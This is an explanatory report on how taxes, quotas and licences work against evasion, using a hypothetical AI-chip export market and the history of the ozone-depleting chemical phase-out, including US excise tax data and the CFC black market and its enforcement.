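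Becker and colleagues argue that the government could set a tax that raises the price above its level under the best-enforced ban. They answer the usual objection, that sellers would go underground, by proposing to raise the penalty for untaxed sales until evasion is unprofitable. Nobody would then evade the tax, so the government would pay only the fixed cost of being ready to catch evaders.

This result assumes that the government can punish evaders as severely as it likes and that every smuggler has the same costs. In the market where some firms hide chips more cheaply than others, 50,000 chips cost less than $15,000 each to hide. A $15,000 tax would then move every sale to the black market and raise nothing, unless the government also strengthened enforcement.

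Their case against bans is strongest when buyers respond weakly to price. For illegal drugs, they use a central estimate of −0.5 for the elasticity of demand, so a 10% higher price cuts consumption by about 5% and raises total spending by about 5%. Competing suppliers spend what they earn on getting the goods to market, so the trade uses more resources even as consumption falls. They calculate that, at this elasticity, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to the users.

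Researchers disagree about how much prohibition raises prices. Miron compared the mark-up between farm and street for cocaine and heroin with the mark-up for several legal goods. He found that prohibition makes both drugs substantially more expensive, but by less than earlier estimates, some of which were increases of ten, twenty or even hundreds of times.

Becker and colleagues also report an opposing argument from Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), who thought bans easier to enforce than taxes. Finding an illegal good is evidence of an offence, whereas an inspector who finds a taxed good must still prove that nobody paid the tax. This argument seems strong for an export ban, since a banned chip in an excluded country is evidence that somebody broke the rules. It is weaker for a domestic quota, because chips with and without permits look the same.

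The case for taxing is also much weaker when the government cares who gets the good. The regulator in *The Market for Illegal Goods* wants to reduce total consumption and treats all of it as equally harmful. A government that wants to deny chips to a particular buyer gains only revenue by selling them to that buyer at a high price. If the surcharge is high enough to stop the buyer from purchasing legally, smugglers have the same incentive as under a ban.

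The paper's advice on which suppliers to pursue may also be wrong for chips. To raise the price of an illegal good, it recommends concentrating enforcement on marginal suppliers, who are typically small, young and financially weak, because they leave the trade first. Pursuing the most efficient suppliers mainly reduces their profits. But a government worried about one large cluster may care more about stopping a smuggler who can deliver thousands of chips at once than about raising the price for other buyers.

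### Does smuggling past a bad rule help?

Bhagwati and Hansen (1973) showed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* that evading a restriction often repairs none of the damage, even when the restriction does more harm than good. In their model of a country trading two goods, smuggling reduces the country's welfare when it takes place alongside legal trade under perfect competition.

Suppose the chips are harmless and the $6,000 tax on each one is a mistake. Firms hide 20,000 chips to evade it, but the price stays at $36,000, so buyers gain nothing. The treasury loses $120 million. Evaders keep $60 million of that and spend the other $60 million on hiding the chips, which benefits nobody.

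Smuggling can help if it is cheap enough to replace legal trade altogether, because the price then falls. If any firm could smuggle chips at the same constant cost, buyers would gain more than the treasury lost only if that cost were below about $600 per chip. If each chip does $6,000 of harm, which would justify the tax, smuggling cannot help at any cost.

Later economists disputed how general the result is. Deardorff and Stolper, in *Effects of Smuggling*, drew on the experience of African countries and made four separate changes to Bhagwati and Hansen's model, each of which gives a reason why smuggling could be beneficial. Jensen, Thursby and Thursby built a model in which stricter enforcement can reduce welfare, and found it consistent with evidence on cigarette smuggling in the United States from 1975 to 1982. For AI chips, people are likely to disagree mainly about whether the restriction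 is worth having. Those who think it is have little reason to count a smuggler's customers as beneficiaries.

### How much evasion does a higher tax cause?

Theory does not settle whether higher taxes lead to more evasion. According to *An Evasive Topic*, a review of research on the hidden economy, the starting point is a 1972 model by Allingham and Sandmo in which a risk-averse taxpayer decides whether to gamble on evasion. In that model a higher tax rate can increase evasion, depending on the assumptions about the penalty and the taxpayer's attitude to risk. If the penalty is a multiple of the tax evaded, a higher rate increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, and Yitzhaki (1974) concluded that evasion would then fall.

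Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, tested the relationship between tax rates and evasion on goods that Hong Kong exported to China in 1998. For each of 1,663 products, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports with China's reported imports, which should match if there is no evasion or error. They measured evasion as the difference between the logarithms of the two figures and compared it with the Chinese tax on the product, including both the tariff and value-added tax.

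Fisman and Wei estimated that a tax rate one percentage point higher went with a gap about 3% larger (2.93%). Differences between low tax rates had little effect, but evasion rose markedly above the median rate of 34% and then levelled off at the highest rates. They suggest that evading may have a fixed cost, which would make a small tax not worth evading. They describe Chinese penalties as depending on the tax evaded, so the rise in evasion with the tax rate contradicts Yitzhaki's prediction.

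Much of the evasion seems to have been mislabelling. For a given tax rate, the gap was larger when similar products carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers declared the higher-taxed products as the lower-taxed ones. In 1996, the highest and lowest rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, this difference in the gap shrank to about 3%. Importers also seem to have understated the value of their goods, but Fisman and Wei found no evidence that they understated total quantities.

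The data are noisy. Chinese customs recorded some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as originating there, which made reported imports exceed reported exports for the average product. Fisman and Wei argue that this should not bias the result, because the same tax applied wherever the goods came from. They also found a similar, slightly smaller effect in how the gaps changed as China cut its taxes between 1997 and 1998. But tax rates explain only a small part of the variation between products, and the study covers only one border in the late 1990s.

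Their estimate also implies that China was losing revenue by taxing so heavily. If each additional percentage point reduces declared imports by 3%, raising the rate above one-third reduces revenue even if the true volume of trade stays the same, and China's average rate was 36%. In the invented chip market, the tax that raises the most revenue falls from $15,000 to $7,500 once firms can hide chips, and it collects $375 million instead of $750 million.

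A $6,000 tax on a $30,000 chip is a rate of 20%, below the level at which Fisman and Wei found much evasion. The comparison is rough, because their rates combined all border taxes and a chip tax would be added to any others. Mislabelling may be a greater danger. A higher tax on faster chips would give importers a reason to declare them as slower models, and an inspector who only counted the chips would not notice.

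## How were taxes, quotas and licences combined to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals?

Governments combined taxes, quotas and licences to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A treaty capped how much each country could make and use, the United States also taxed them, and governments later required licences to import or export them.

The best known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that were first used for refrigeration in the 1930s. According to Hammitt's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (2009), by the 1970s they were also used in spray cans, air conditioning, foams and cleaning solvents. Many industries bought CFCs, but only a few firms made them. Halons, a related group containing bromine, were used to put out fires in aircraft and military vehicles.

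CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Several countries banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, but this was not enough, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

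### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country in the world has since joined. It first covered five CFCs and three halons, and its members agreed to cut their CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s.

The Protocol sets a quota on each country's production and another on its consumption. Consumption has a special meaning here:

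Consumption = ozone-depletion potential × (production + imports − exports), added up over the chemicals in a group

Ozone-depletion potential is a chemical's damage per unit of mass relative to CFC-11. It is 1.0 for CFC-12, the refrigerant in older car air conditioners, and 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics. If a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12, exports 30 tonnes of it and imports 20 tonnes of CFC-113, its consumption is 70 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.8, or 86 weighted tonnes. The country can meet a lower limit by giving up whichever CFC is easiest to replace.

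This rule lets governments monitor production and trade instead of measuring emissions. Hammitt explains that although the chemicals do harm only when they escape, production and trade are much easier to monitor. The rule counts a CFC as consumed in the year when a firm makes or imports it, even if the chemical then stays in a warehouse or a refrigerator for a decade.

Members tightened the quota over time. In London in 1990 they extended it from 8 chemicals to 20 and agreed to end CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved that date up to the end of 1995, limited CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level for the last two years, and set an earlier end date for halons. They also added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage than CFCs and had begun to replace them. Industrial countries must stop making HCFCs by 2030.

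Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. Trellis' *It's time to bring back the Montreal Protocol principles* puts the extra time they received at roughly a decade. Richer countries accounted for 75% to 80% of CFCs, so the delay added little to the world total at first. A Multilateral Fund financed by industrial countries helps developing countries pay for the change to other chemicals.

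Countries outside the Protocol could have undermined it by making CFCs for everyone else, so it bans trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. Rooper (2024), in *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees*, calls this ban the Protocol's most stringent feature and gives it and the help for poorer countries much of the credit for universal membership. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as other countries joined.

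Licences came last. In 1997, after a black market had appeared, members agreed that each would license imports and exports of new, used and recycled chemicals. The licences were meant to give officials a record of each legal shipment that the exporting and importing countries could compare, not to block sales to one dangerous buyer.

Economists have disputed whether the Montreal Protocol changed anything. Some argued that countries join only agreements that commit them to what they would have done anyway, and saw the Protocol as an example. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the CFC emissions implied by the treaty with those expected if countries had not cooperated. The answer depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody could observe.

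### Free allowances for the producers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the American quota into tradable permits called allowances. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), the EPA planned to give them to the five domestic producers and several importers in proportion to their 1986 volumes. A production allowance let a firm make a chemical, and a consumption allowance let it sell the chemical in the United States. The five producers received all the production allowances and almost all the consumption allowances.

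Firms could trade allowances, and they could also convert an allowance for one chemical into an allowance for another at a rate set by ozone-depletion potential. An allowance for 10 pounds of CFC-12 could therefore be converted into one for 12.5 pounds of CFC-113. This kept the total damage fixed while trading determined which CFC firms gave up first.

The EPA regulated a few producers and importers, so it didn't have to decide how much of the chemicals each refrigerator factory or electronics plant needed. Hammitt reports the EPA's estimate that technical rules for every use would have required 32 staff and cost firms $300 million a year in paperwork. The allowance system needed 4 staff and cost firms $2.4 million a year.

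The EPA also set licence-like rules for particular uses. It prohibited the chemicals in certain products, required training and equipment for people who serviced refrigeration, and banned sales of small quantities, which kept CFCs away from amateur mechanics.

Because producers received the allowances for free, they kept the scarcity rent, as in the hypothetical chip market. The Federal Trade Commission staff warned that this windfall could weaken their incentive to innovate and encourage firms to spend money lobbying for a larger share. The EPA was considering an auction or a fee to recover the money. The staff preferred an auction because bidders would reveal what the allowances were worth, whereas officials setting a fee would have to estimate it.

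The staff also worried that five firms might not compete very hard. A producer with many allowances could leave some unused to push up the price, so the staff suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign hoarded allowances.

### The tax

Congress chose a tax instead of an auction. It started on 1 January 1990, and its amount depends on a chemical's ozone-depletion potential:

Tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion potential

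The base tax rate was $1.37 a pound in 1990. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research and advocacy group, says this was about twice the price of the product at the time, which implies a price of roughly 70 cents a pound. If producers passed on the whole tax, buyers paid about three times as much as before.

The tax rate rose to $1.67 in 1992 for the chemicals first covered. After President George H. W. Bush announced in February 1992 that the United States would speed up its phase-out, Congress doubled the rate to $3.35 for 1993 and scheduled a $1 increase for each of the next two years. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Imposition of tax*, sets the rate for later years at $5.35 plus 45 cents for each year after 1995, or $19.30 in 2026.

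In 1995, the U.S. tax on a pound of an ozone-depleting chemical was $5.35 multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion potential. CFC-12, with a potential of 1.0, was taxed at $5.35 a pound. Halon-1301, which has a potential of 10 in the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules*, was taxed at $53.50, and methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent with a potential of 0.1, at about 54 cents.

| Year | Tax on a pound of CFC-12 | Tax on a pound of methyl chloroform | Tax on a pound of halon-1301 |
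|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $0.14 | $0.25 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $0.21 | $0.25 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $0.44 | $43.50 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $0.54 | $53.50 |
| 2026 | $19.30 | $1.93 | $193.00 |

The halon column shows how far Congress departed from the formula at first. In 1993 the formula alone would have put the tax on halon-1301 at $33.50 a pound, but a special rule reduced it to less than 1% of that. Makers of rigid insulating foam paid about 25 cents a pound that year, and makers of asthma inhalers paid $1.67. A uniform charge per unit of harm would have cut use where that was cheapest, but Congress gave up some of this advantage to protect particular users.

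Firms that expected a higher tax rate in January had a reason to buy heavily in December, so Congress taxed existing stocks too. Boroshok explains the rule in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Anyone other than the maker or importer who held the chemicals for sale or further manufacture on 1 January owed the difference between the old and new rates. A wholesaler with 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 at the start of 1993 owed $16,800. Most stocks of less than 400 pounds were exempt that year.

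The tax applied to few businesses. In 1993, 197 businesses reported tax on chemicals they had sold or used, 533 on imported products and 1,032 on stocks they held. The revenue went into the government's general budget, with none of it set aside for the ozone layer.

### Imports, exports and recycled chemicals

A tax on American CFCs alone would have helped foreign manufacturers. A Japanese electronics firm could have cleaned its circuit boards with untaxed CFC-113 and sold the boards for less than an American rival. Congress therefore taxed imported products made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the finished product. The charge equals the tax those chemicals would have incurred if sold in the United States.

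Importers could calculate the tax on a product by documenting how much of each chemical the manufacturer had used, or by using a standard weight from an IRS table based on the usual American method of production. If the table didn't list the product, they could pay 1% of its value.

The table assigned 0.0357 pounds of CFC-113 to a laptop, so the 1993 tax on one was about 10 cents. The tax on a household dehumidifier, which was assigned 0.344 pounds of CFC-12, was $1.15. If the table had left out laptops, an importer without records would have owed $10 on a $1,000 machine. Rooper argues that the high default encouraged importers to supply better data. She reports that border enforcement was poor at first but improved quickly as the customs service and the IRS worked together more closely.

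The ozone tax on imported products raised $80.1 million in 1993, about 11% of the tax's total revenue. Nearly half of the import revenue came from electronics made with CFC-113.

Congress exempted exports from the tax up to a limit. Roughly speaking, a firm that had exported 10% of its output in 1986 could export 10% of its permitted output tax-free. Boroshok explains that lawmakers wanted countries outside the treaty to keep getting fairly cheap chemicals, because those countries might otherwise have built their own factories.

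Chemicals recycled in the United States were also exempt. Most had already been taxed once, and taxing them again would have discouraged people from recovering old refrigerant. In 1995 the exemption gave recycled CFC-12 a tax advantage of $5.35 a pound over newly made CFC-12. The tax on two identical cylinders therefore depended on where their contents had come from.

### What the returns show

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance gives the tax's first-year revenue as $360 million, but this figure may be unreliable because the institute's 1995 rate ($3.10) and 1994 revenue (over $1 billion) both disagree with the official figures. The IRS recorded revenue of $580 million for 1992. Its detailed figures begin with 1993, and Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* continues them. The amounts of CFC-12 in the last column are the tax paid on it divided by the rate.

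| Year | Revenue | Taxed chemicals sold or used | CFC-12 sold or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $757 million | 375 million pounds | About 137 million pounds |
| 1994 | $612 million | 195 million pounds | 73 million pounds |
| 1995 | $515 million | 135 million pounds | About 50 million pounds |

The base tax rate rose by 60% between 1993 and 1995, but revenue fell by almost a third because sales fell by nearly two-thirds. CFC-12 accounted for most of the revenue throughout.

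Stocks, by contrast, rose because firms other than the makers and importers were preparing for the end of production. These firms held 58.1 million pounds in January 1994, up 35% in a year, and 62.3 million pounds in January 1995. The tax on stocks did not stop them from stockpiling, since it added only $1 a pound to the cost of holding CFC-12 over the new year.

Sales fell quickly while the tax was rising, but the quota was also shrinking and substitutes were becoming available, so these figures are not enough to attribute the fall to the tax.

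### Did the tax or the quota cause the fall?

Boroshok describes two views of the tax. One, which she traces to the economist Thomas Barthold, is that the tax raised prices enough to cut use further than the treaty required. The other, for which she cites Merrill and Rousso, is that the quota would have raised prices anyway, and the tax only took money that producers would otherwise have kept.

The invented chip market shows how both could be true at different times. A quota of 80,000 chips raises the price from $30,000 to $36,000. If the government adds a tax of $2,000 per chip, buyers still get 80,000 chips at $36,000 each. The treasury receives $2,000 per chip, and the value of a permit falls from $6,000 to $4,000. A tax of up to $6,000 only moves money from permit holders to the treasury. A tax of $9,000 raises the price to $39,000, so buyers want only 70,000 chips and 10,000 permits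 go unused.

Unused allowances would therefore be evidence that the quota did not limit sales. But a good substitute can have the same effect as a tax. If a substitute reduces what buyers will pay for each chip by $9,000, they will want only 70,000 chips even without a tax.

Boroshok reports that American production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals fell faster than the treaty required. She credits this partly to the Clean Air Act of 1990, the American law behind the phase-out, and partly to the chemical industry's development of HCFCs. The faster fall is weak evidence that the tax worked, because a stricter domestic quota could produce the same result.

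The last two years before the ban allow a better test. The limit on CFCs was a quarter of the 1986 level in both 1994 and 1995, yet taxed sales of CFC-12 fell by about 31% between the two years. Sales of all taxed chemicals, weighted by ozone-depletion potential, fell by about 38%, so firms were not just using their CFC-12 allowances to make other CFCs. The unchanged limit cannot by itself explain the fall, which counts against the idea that the tax only captured a rent created by the quota.

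The extra $1 of tax may not have been the cause. Buyers knew that production would end in December 1995, so many were replacing CFCs, and some already had large stocks. The five producers may also have chosen to make less than their allowances permitted, as the Federal Trade Commission staff had feared.

Halons fit the rival view better. The tax on halon-1301 was only 25 cents a pound until the end of 1993, so it can have done little to reduce halon use in 1992 and 1993, except by warning buyers of the coming increase. The tax rose to $43.50 a pound in 1994, when production was already ending. Makers and importers paid $34,000 that year, the tax on fewer than 800 pounds.

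The European Union used tradable permits without a common tax, although some member states added taxes of their own. Like the United States, it ended CFC production by 1996, with minor exemptions. Hammitt notes that CFCs seem to have been cheaper in Europe than in the United States, which suggests that the cuts were easier or that European governments relied more on direct rules. One reason the cuts may have been easier is that every country had to cut by the same percentage from its 1986 level. The United States had already removed CFCs from most spray cans by then, while Europe could still do so at fairly low cost. The European record suggests that a country could meet the deadline without an American-style tax, but it does not show how fast American sales would have fallen without one.

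According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the United States taxed the chemicals covered in the first two rounds of the Montreal Protocol but is phasing out HCFCs with allowances alone. This suggests that a quota can work without a tax when users can buy substitutes.

### Substitutes and DuPont

The most important substitutes came from the companies that made CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The tax began almost two years later, so it cannot have caused that decision, though DuPont may have expected further regulation.

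American producers had also come to support an international agreement. Hammitt attributes this partly to a fear that the United States would otherwise regulate them while their foreign competitors went unregulated. They also supported it because ending CFCs everywhere would create a worldwide market for replacements, which American firms were among the first to develop.

The tax helped these replacements compete by giving each new substitute a price advantage that grew every year. In 1995 the tax on CFC-12 was $5.35 a pound, while Congress did not tax HCFCs. Under the tax formula, the tax on HCFC-22, which has an ozone-depletion potential of 0.05, would have been 27 cents a pound. The coming ban also assured makers of substitutes that customers would eventually have to switch. Because the two policies reinforced each other, their effects are difficult to separate.

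Substitutes worked better in new products than in old ones. By the end of 1995, building owners had replaced only about 26% of the large cooling machines that ran on CFCs. Car owners had replaced the CFC-12 systems in only 5,000 of the roughly 90 million cars on the road with air conditioning. A car needs so little refrigerant that a few dollars of tax per pound gave its owner almost no reason to convert it.

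The quota appears to have guaranteed the end of production, and the tax probably sped up the decline of CFCs before then, though it is impossible to tell from these figures by how much. The tax also raised almost $2.5 billion between 1992 and 1995, some of which would otherwise have gone to firms that had received their allowances for free.

The tax captured much less of the scarcity rent after the ban. Boroshok cites estimates that Americans had stockpiled between 90 and 150 million pounds of CFCs, which sold at retail for $28 to $40 a pound. The tax in 1996 was $5.80 a pound, but owners of existing stocks owed only that year's increase of 45 cents. Even after distribution costs, most of the price increase went to whoever already had CFCs to sell. About 90% of the stockpile was in the warehouses of chemical, car and packaging manufacturers and committed to larger companies under long-term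 contracts, which left small repair businesses to compete for the rest.

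## Why did a black market in ozone-depleting chemicals appear, and what reduced it?

American repair shops that could not get enough CFC-12 from the legal stockpile could buy it from smugglers. The smugglers got it from factories in Russia, China and India, which were still making it, and charged several times what it cost abroad. This trade had begun before the ban, while American companies were still producing CFCs and Congress was raising the tax on CFCs every year.

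Most of the demand came from older cars. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) summarises a report for the EPA that put American demand for CFC-12 at 27 million pounds a year, 83% of it for vehicle air conditioning. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) puts the cost of converting a car to a new refrigerant at between $200 and $800. If a recharge took three pounds of CFC-12, the refrigerant cost only $60 even at $20 a pound. A garage that bought from smugglers could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 per canister.

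### The smuggler's margin

In September 1995 the Roanoke Times published figures from the environmental group Ozone Action that put the price of a 30-pound cylinder of CFCs at $70 in Europe and $242 in the United States. In January 1997, a year after the ban, the Associated Press' *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* put the price at less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. The table compares each price gap with the excise tax, using the 1996 rate for the later figures.

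| Per pound | September 1995, before the ban | Around the end of 1996, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price abroad | $2.33 | Less than $2 |
| American price | $8.07 | $13 to $20 |
| Gap | About $5.70 | At least $11 to $18 |
| Excise tax on CFC-12 | $5.35 | $5.80 |
| Tax as a share of the gap | About 93% | At most 32% to 53% |

Smugglers had to cover shipping, false papers and middlemen out of this gap.

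The tax accounted for nearly all of the 1995 gap between American and European CFC-12 prices. With import duties, the total charge was almost $6 a pound, slightly more than the gap. The quota seems to have added little to the price, since DuPont chose to make less than its allowances permitted after smuggled supplies had pushed prices down. Without the tax, American CFC-12 would have cost about as much as European CFC-12, at least at first. But the lower price would have increased demand, and the quota might then have raised the price on its own.

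After the ban, the tax still equalled a third or a half of the gap, but it no longer determined the price. Nobody could legally make or import new CFC-12 for ordinary use, so the price depended on what repair shops would pay for a fixed stockpile. If Congress had abolished the tax in 1996, the stockpile would have been no larger, so the price would probably have stayed the same. The ban therefore accounts for almost all of the gap after it took effect.

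Smugglers ran little risk of losing a shipment. Officials told the Associated Press that they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds of refrigerant so far, and that about 20 million pounds had crossed the border illegally in 1996 alone. Even if every seizure had taken place that year, smugglers would have lost only 7.5% of what they brought in. By Becker's condition, at that seizure rate, a smuggler who gains $11 on each pound that gets through is deterred only if he loses about $136 on each pound caught, but the confiscated refrigerant had cost him less than $2 a pound.

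### Recycled chemicals, transit and late phase-outs

Smugglers often brought CFCs through a port openly, by claiming one of the exceptions in the rules.

The Montreal Protocol's limits did not count recycled CFCs, and the American tax exempted some of them, so traders passed off new CFC-12 as recycled. Mahoney, in *Imported CFC-12 bypasses tax, sells for less, say producers*, reported suspicions that importers were adding oil or moisture to new CFC-12 to make it look used. The tax law was vague about used refrigerant from abroad, and a federal appeals court did not rule until 2002 that refrigerant recovered from machinery in China did not qualify for the exemption (Welch 2017, *HFC Smuggling*).

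Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, posed as buyers of CFCs. EIA's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) describes a British company that obtained a European licence in 1995 to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which was still making new CFCs and had little reason to recover old ones. One Chinese trader offered the investigators fake recycling certificates. Another said some customers asked him to reduce the purity of CFC-12 so that it would pass as recycled. In 2003 a broker in Singapore explained how smugglers put new CFCs into mining equipment in South Africa, took them straight out and sold them to the United States as recycled. American officials then stopped licensing imports of recycled CFCs from South Africa.

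Goods passing through a country on their way elsewhere were also exempt from its rules. EPA's *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling* (1998) describes 1,200 cylinders from Russia that were supposed to continue to Mexico but went by truck to Long Island, where they were worth about $720,000, or $20 a pound. In a much larger case, a Florida shipping company imported more than 3,000 tonnes of CFCs and claimed in its filings that it had re-exported them. Its manager received a five-year prison sentence.

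The later deadline for developing countries kept CFCs cheap and plentiful. EIA reports that China increased its production from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. Companies in industrial countries could also keep making CFCs for export to developing countries. EIA complained in its 2001 report *Unfinished Business* that some European producers took little interest in where their exports ended up. DeSombre points out that because some production remained legal, finding CFCs was not in itself evidence of a crime.

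Russia was supposed to follow the timetable for industrial countries but announced that it could not afford to. The Independent reported in 1995 that Russian factories could make at least 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than Russia needed.

### How large was the trade?

Estimates of smuggling into the United States vary widely. The report that Mahoney summarised put illegal imports at 15 to 30 million pounds for 1994 and 1995 together. EIA gives the official estimate for those years as 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes, which looks like the same range in short tons of 2,000 pounds. Welch cites more than 9,000 tons a year. Ozone Action assumed 22,000 tons a year, or 44 million pounds, when it calculated the lost tax revenue.

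According to tax records, firms paid tax on about 123 million pounds of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995, so smuggling of 15 to 30 million pounds would have added 12% to 24% to the American supply. DeSombre cites a similar industry estimate, that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. At the tax rates of those years, the treasury lost somewhere between $65 million and $160 million.

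Smuggling also weakens the earlier evidence that the tax reduced consumption. If smuggling increased between 1994 and 1995, part of the fall in taxed sales came from buyers who switched to untaxed CFCs.

Accounts conflict on whether smuggling fell after the ban. According to the report for the EPA, smuggling in 1996 and 1997 was half that of the previous two years, which would be at most 15 million pounds. But officials told the Associated Press that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in 1996 alone, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* reported in January 1999 that the trade had exploded after the ban. The EPA report is probably the better guide, because it came later and compared illegal imports with stocks and demand. However, it attributed the decline to law enforcement, and the EPA, which commissioned it, was one of the enforcement agencies. Its high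 estimates were also more than double its low ones.

EIA cites an estimate by industry analysts that Europe's black market handled 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, but does not explain how they arrived at it.

### Did the tax cause the smuggling?

Smuggling estimates suggest that the American tax was not the main cause of the black market. Europe's taxes on CFCs were smaller, according to DeSombre, yet the industry estimate of smuggling there, equivalent to 22 to 44 million pounds a year, is higher than the EPA report's estimate for the United States.

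The best-documented European smuggler was a German company called Taifun. Over three years it imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China. The shipping papers listed the chemicals as a legal substitute, and Taifun told its customers they were recycled stocks from the German military. A Belgian buyer became suspicious when cylinders arrived with Chinese markings, and tests showed the contents were too pure to have been recycled. EIA reports that CFC-12 then cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 a kilogram in the European Union as recycled material. The difference, about $15 a pound, was as large as the American gap after the ban.

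Not all CFCs in Europe were so expensive. The Independent reported that prices stayed flat or rose only slowly after the European Union banned production in January 1995, and took this as a sign that supplies were ample and partly illegal. DeSombre also links the low prices to smuggling. Hammitt's explanation is that Europeans could cut their use more cheaply, which would also have kept prices low, so we can't tell from prices alone how much smuggling there was.

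Traders also smuggled CFCs into India, which still made them legally around 2000 but charged a 54% tax on imports to protect its producers. Nepal charged only 5%, so traders sent CFCs through Indian ports to Nepal under customs seal, then carried them back across the border, often on handcarts. On CFCs worth $2 a kilogram, the difference in tax was only about $1 a kilogram. In the United States, smugglers also brought in HCFC-22, which the government was phasing out with allowances and no tax.

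| Market | What raised the legal price | Reported smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 in the United States, 1994–95 | Mainly the excise tax | 15 to 30 million pounds over two years |
| CFCs in the European Union, mid-1990s | A production ban, with some smaller taxes | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year |
| CFCs in India, early 1999 to mid-2000 | A higher import tax than in Nepal | 880 tonnes |
| HCFC-22 in the United States, cases from 2010 | Allowances without a tax | 418 tonnes in one case and 101 tonnes in another |

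The Indian figure is hard to reproduce. Nepal declared imports of only 420 tonnes in that period and used about 50 tonnes a year, so its recorded surplus accounts for less than half of the 880 tonnes.

The tax on CFCs appears to have started the American black market earlier than a ban alone would have. Europe's experience suggests that smuggling would have been profitable in the United States once the ban took effect, even without the tax.

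### What reduced the smuggling

In 1995 the American government formed a task force of customs officers, the FBI, the EPA and the Justice Department. EIA states that between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty to smuggling or were convicted of it. It also reports that courts imposed $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison, defendants paid $30 million in restitution, and officials seized 900 tonnes of CFCs. EIA cites no source for these totals.

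These penalties look small compared with the profits. The prison terms average less than eight months per defendant. If the EPA report's estimates are right, smugglers brought in between 22.5 and 45 million pounds from 1994 to 1997. At the margins in the first table, they would have made roughly $170 million to $440 million before costs, compared with $70 million in fines and restitution. The comparison is rough because the penalties and the smuggling cover different years, but fines and restitution alone probably did not make smuggling unprofitable.

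Buying smuggled CFCs was also risky. The EPA warned buyers that customs officers could confiscate the chemicals even if they had been bought from a reputable wholesaler, and that the tax authorities might then audit the business. DeSombre found that large industrial users mostly avoided the black market because they worried about the law and, above all, about impurities that could damage expensive equipment.

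The best evidence that enforcement worked is that American smuggling fell by an estimated half in 1996 and 1997. The margin per pound at least doubled in those years, which should have attracted more smugglers unless the risk had also increased. However, some of the trade only moved from Florida to the Mexican border, according to the Associated Press.

European governments acted later and punished smugglers less severely. In 2001 the director of Taifun received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. At the full $33 a kilogram, the company's 650 tonnes of CFCs would have brought in over $21 million before costs, about a hundred times the fine. Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* (2000) reported that the European chemical industry's association still considered smuggling a severe problem after the authorities broke up the ring.

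EIA credits a change in European law with reducing the market. The European Union at first banned only the production of CFCs, so traders could claim that theirs were old stock. It later banned most sales and uses too. CFCs on sale then became evidence of an offence, which fits Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that bans are easier to enforce than taxes.

The Montreal Protocol's licensing system gave customs officers legal grounds to seize unlicensed shipments, but members had until January 2000 to set it up, too late to explain the American decline. Since 2006, officials in importing and exporting countries have been able to check licences with each other before a shipment leaves. EIA, citing submissions for a 2019 customs award, reports that such checks stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade between 11 countries.

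Licences do little to stop smugglers who mislabel chemicals. In 2005 a Chinese exporter told EIA's investigators that it had used up its export licence, and offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, a legal replacement. Customs officers can detect this only by testing the contents, so the United Nations Environment Programme gave customs services handheld testing devices. Joint operations by customs services in 21 countries also helped, seizing 796 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances from 2006 to 2009.

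Governments were less thorough in sharing what they found. They reported 559 cases of illegal trade to the Protocol's secretariat for 2002 to early 2023, totalling about 1,781 tonnes. EIA counted 5,866 tonnes in public reports of seizures over the same period. In 2007 the Protocol's members supported in principle stronger measures such as tracking goods in transit, but they never carried out most of them.

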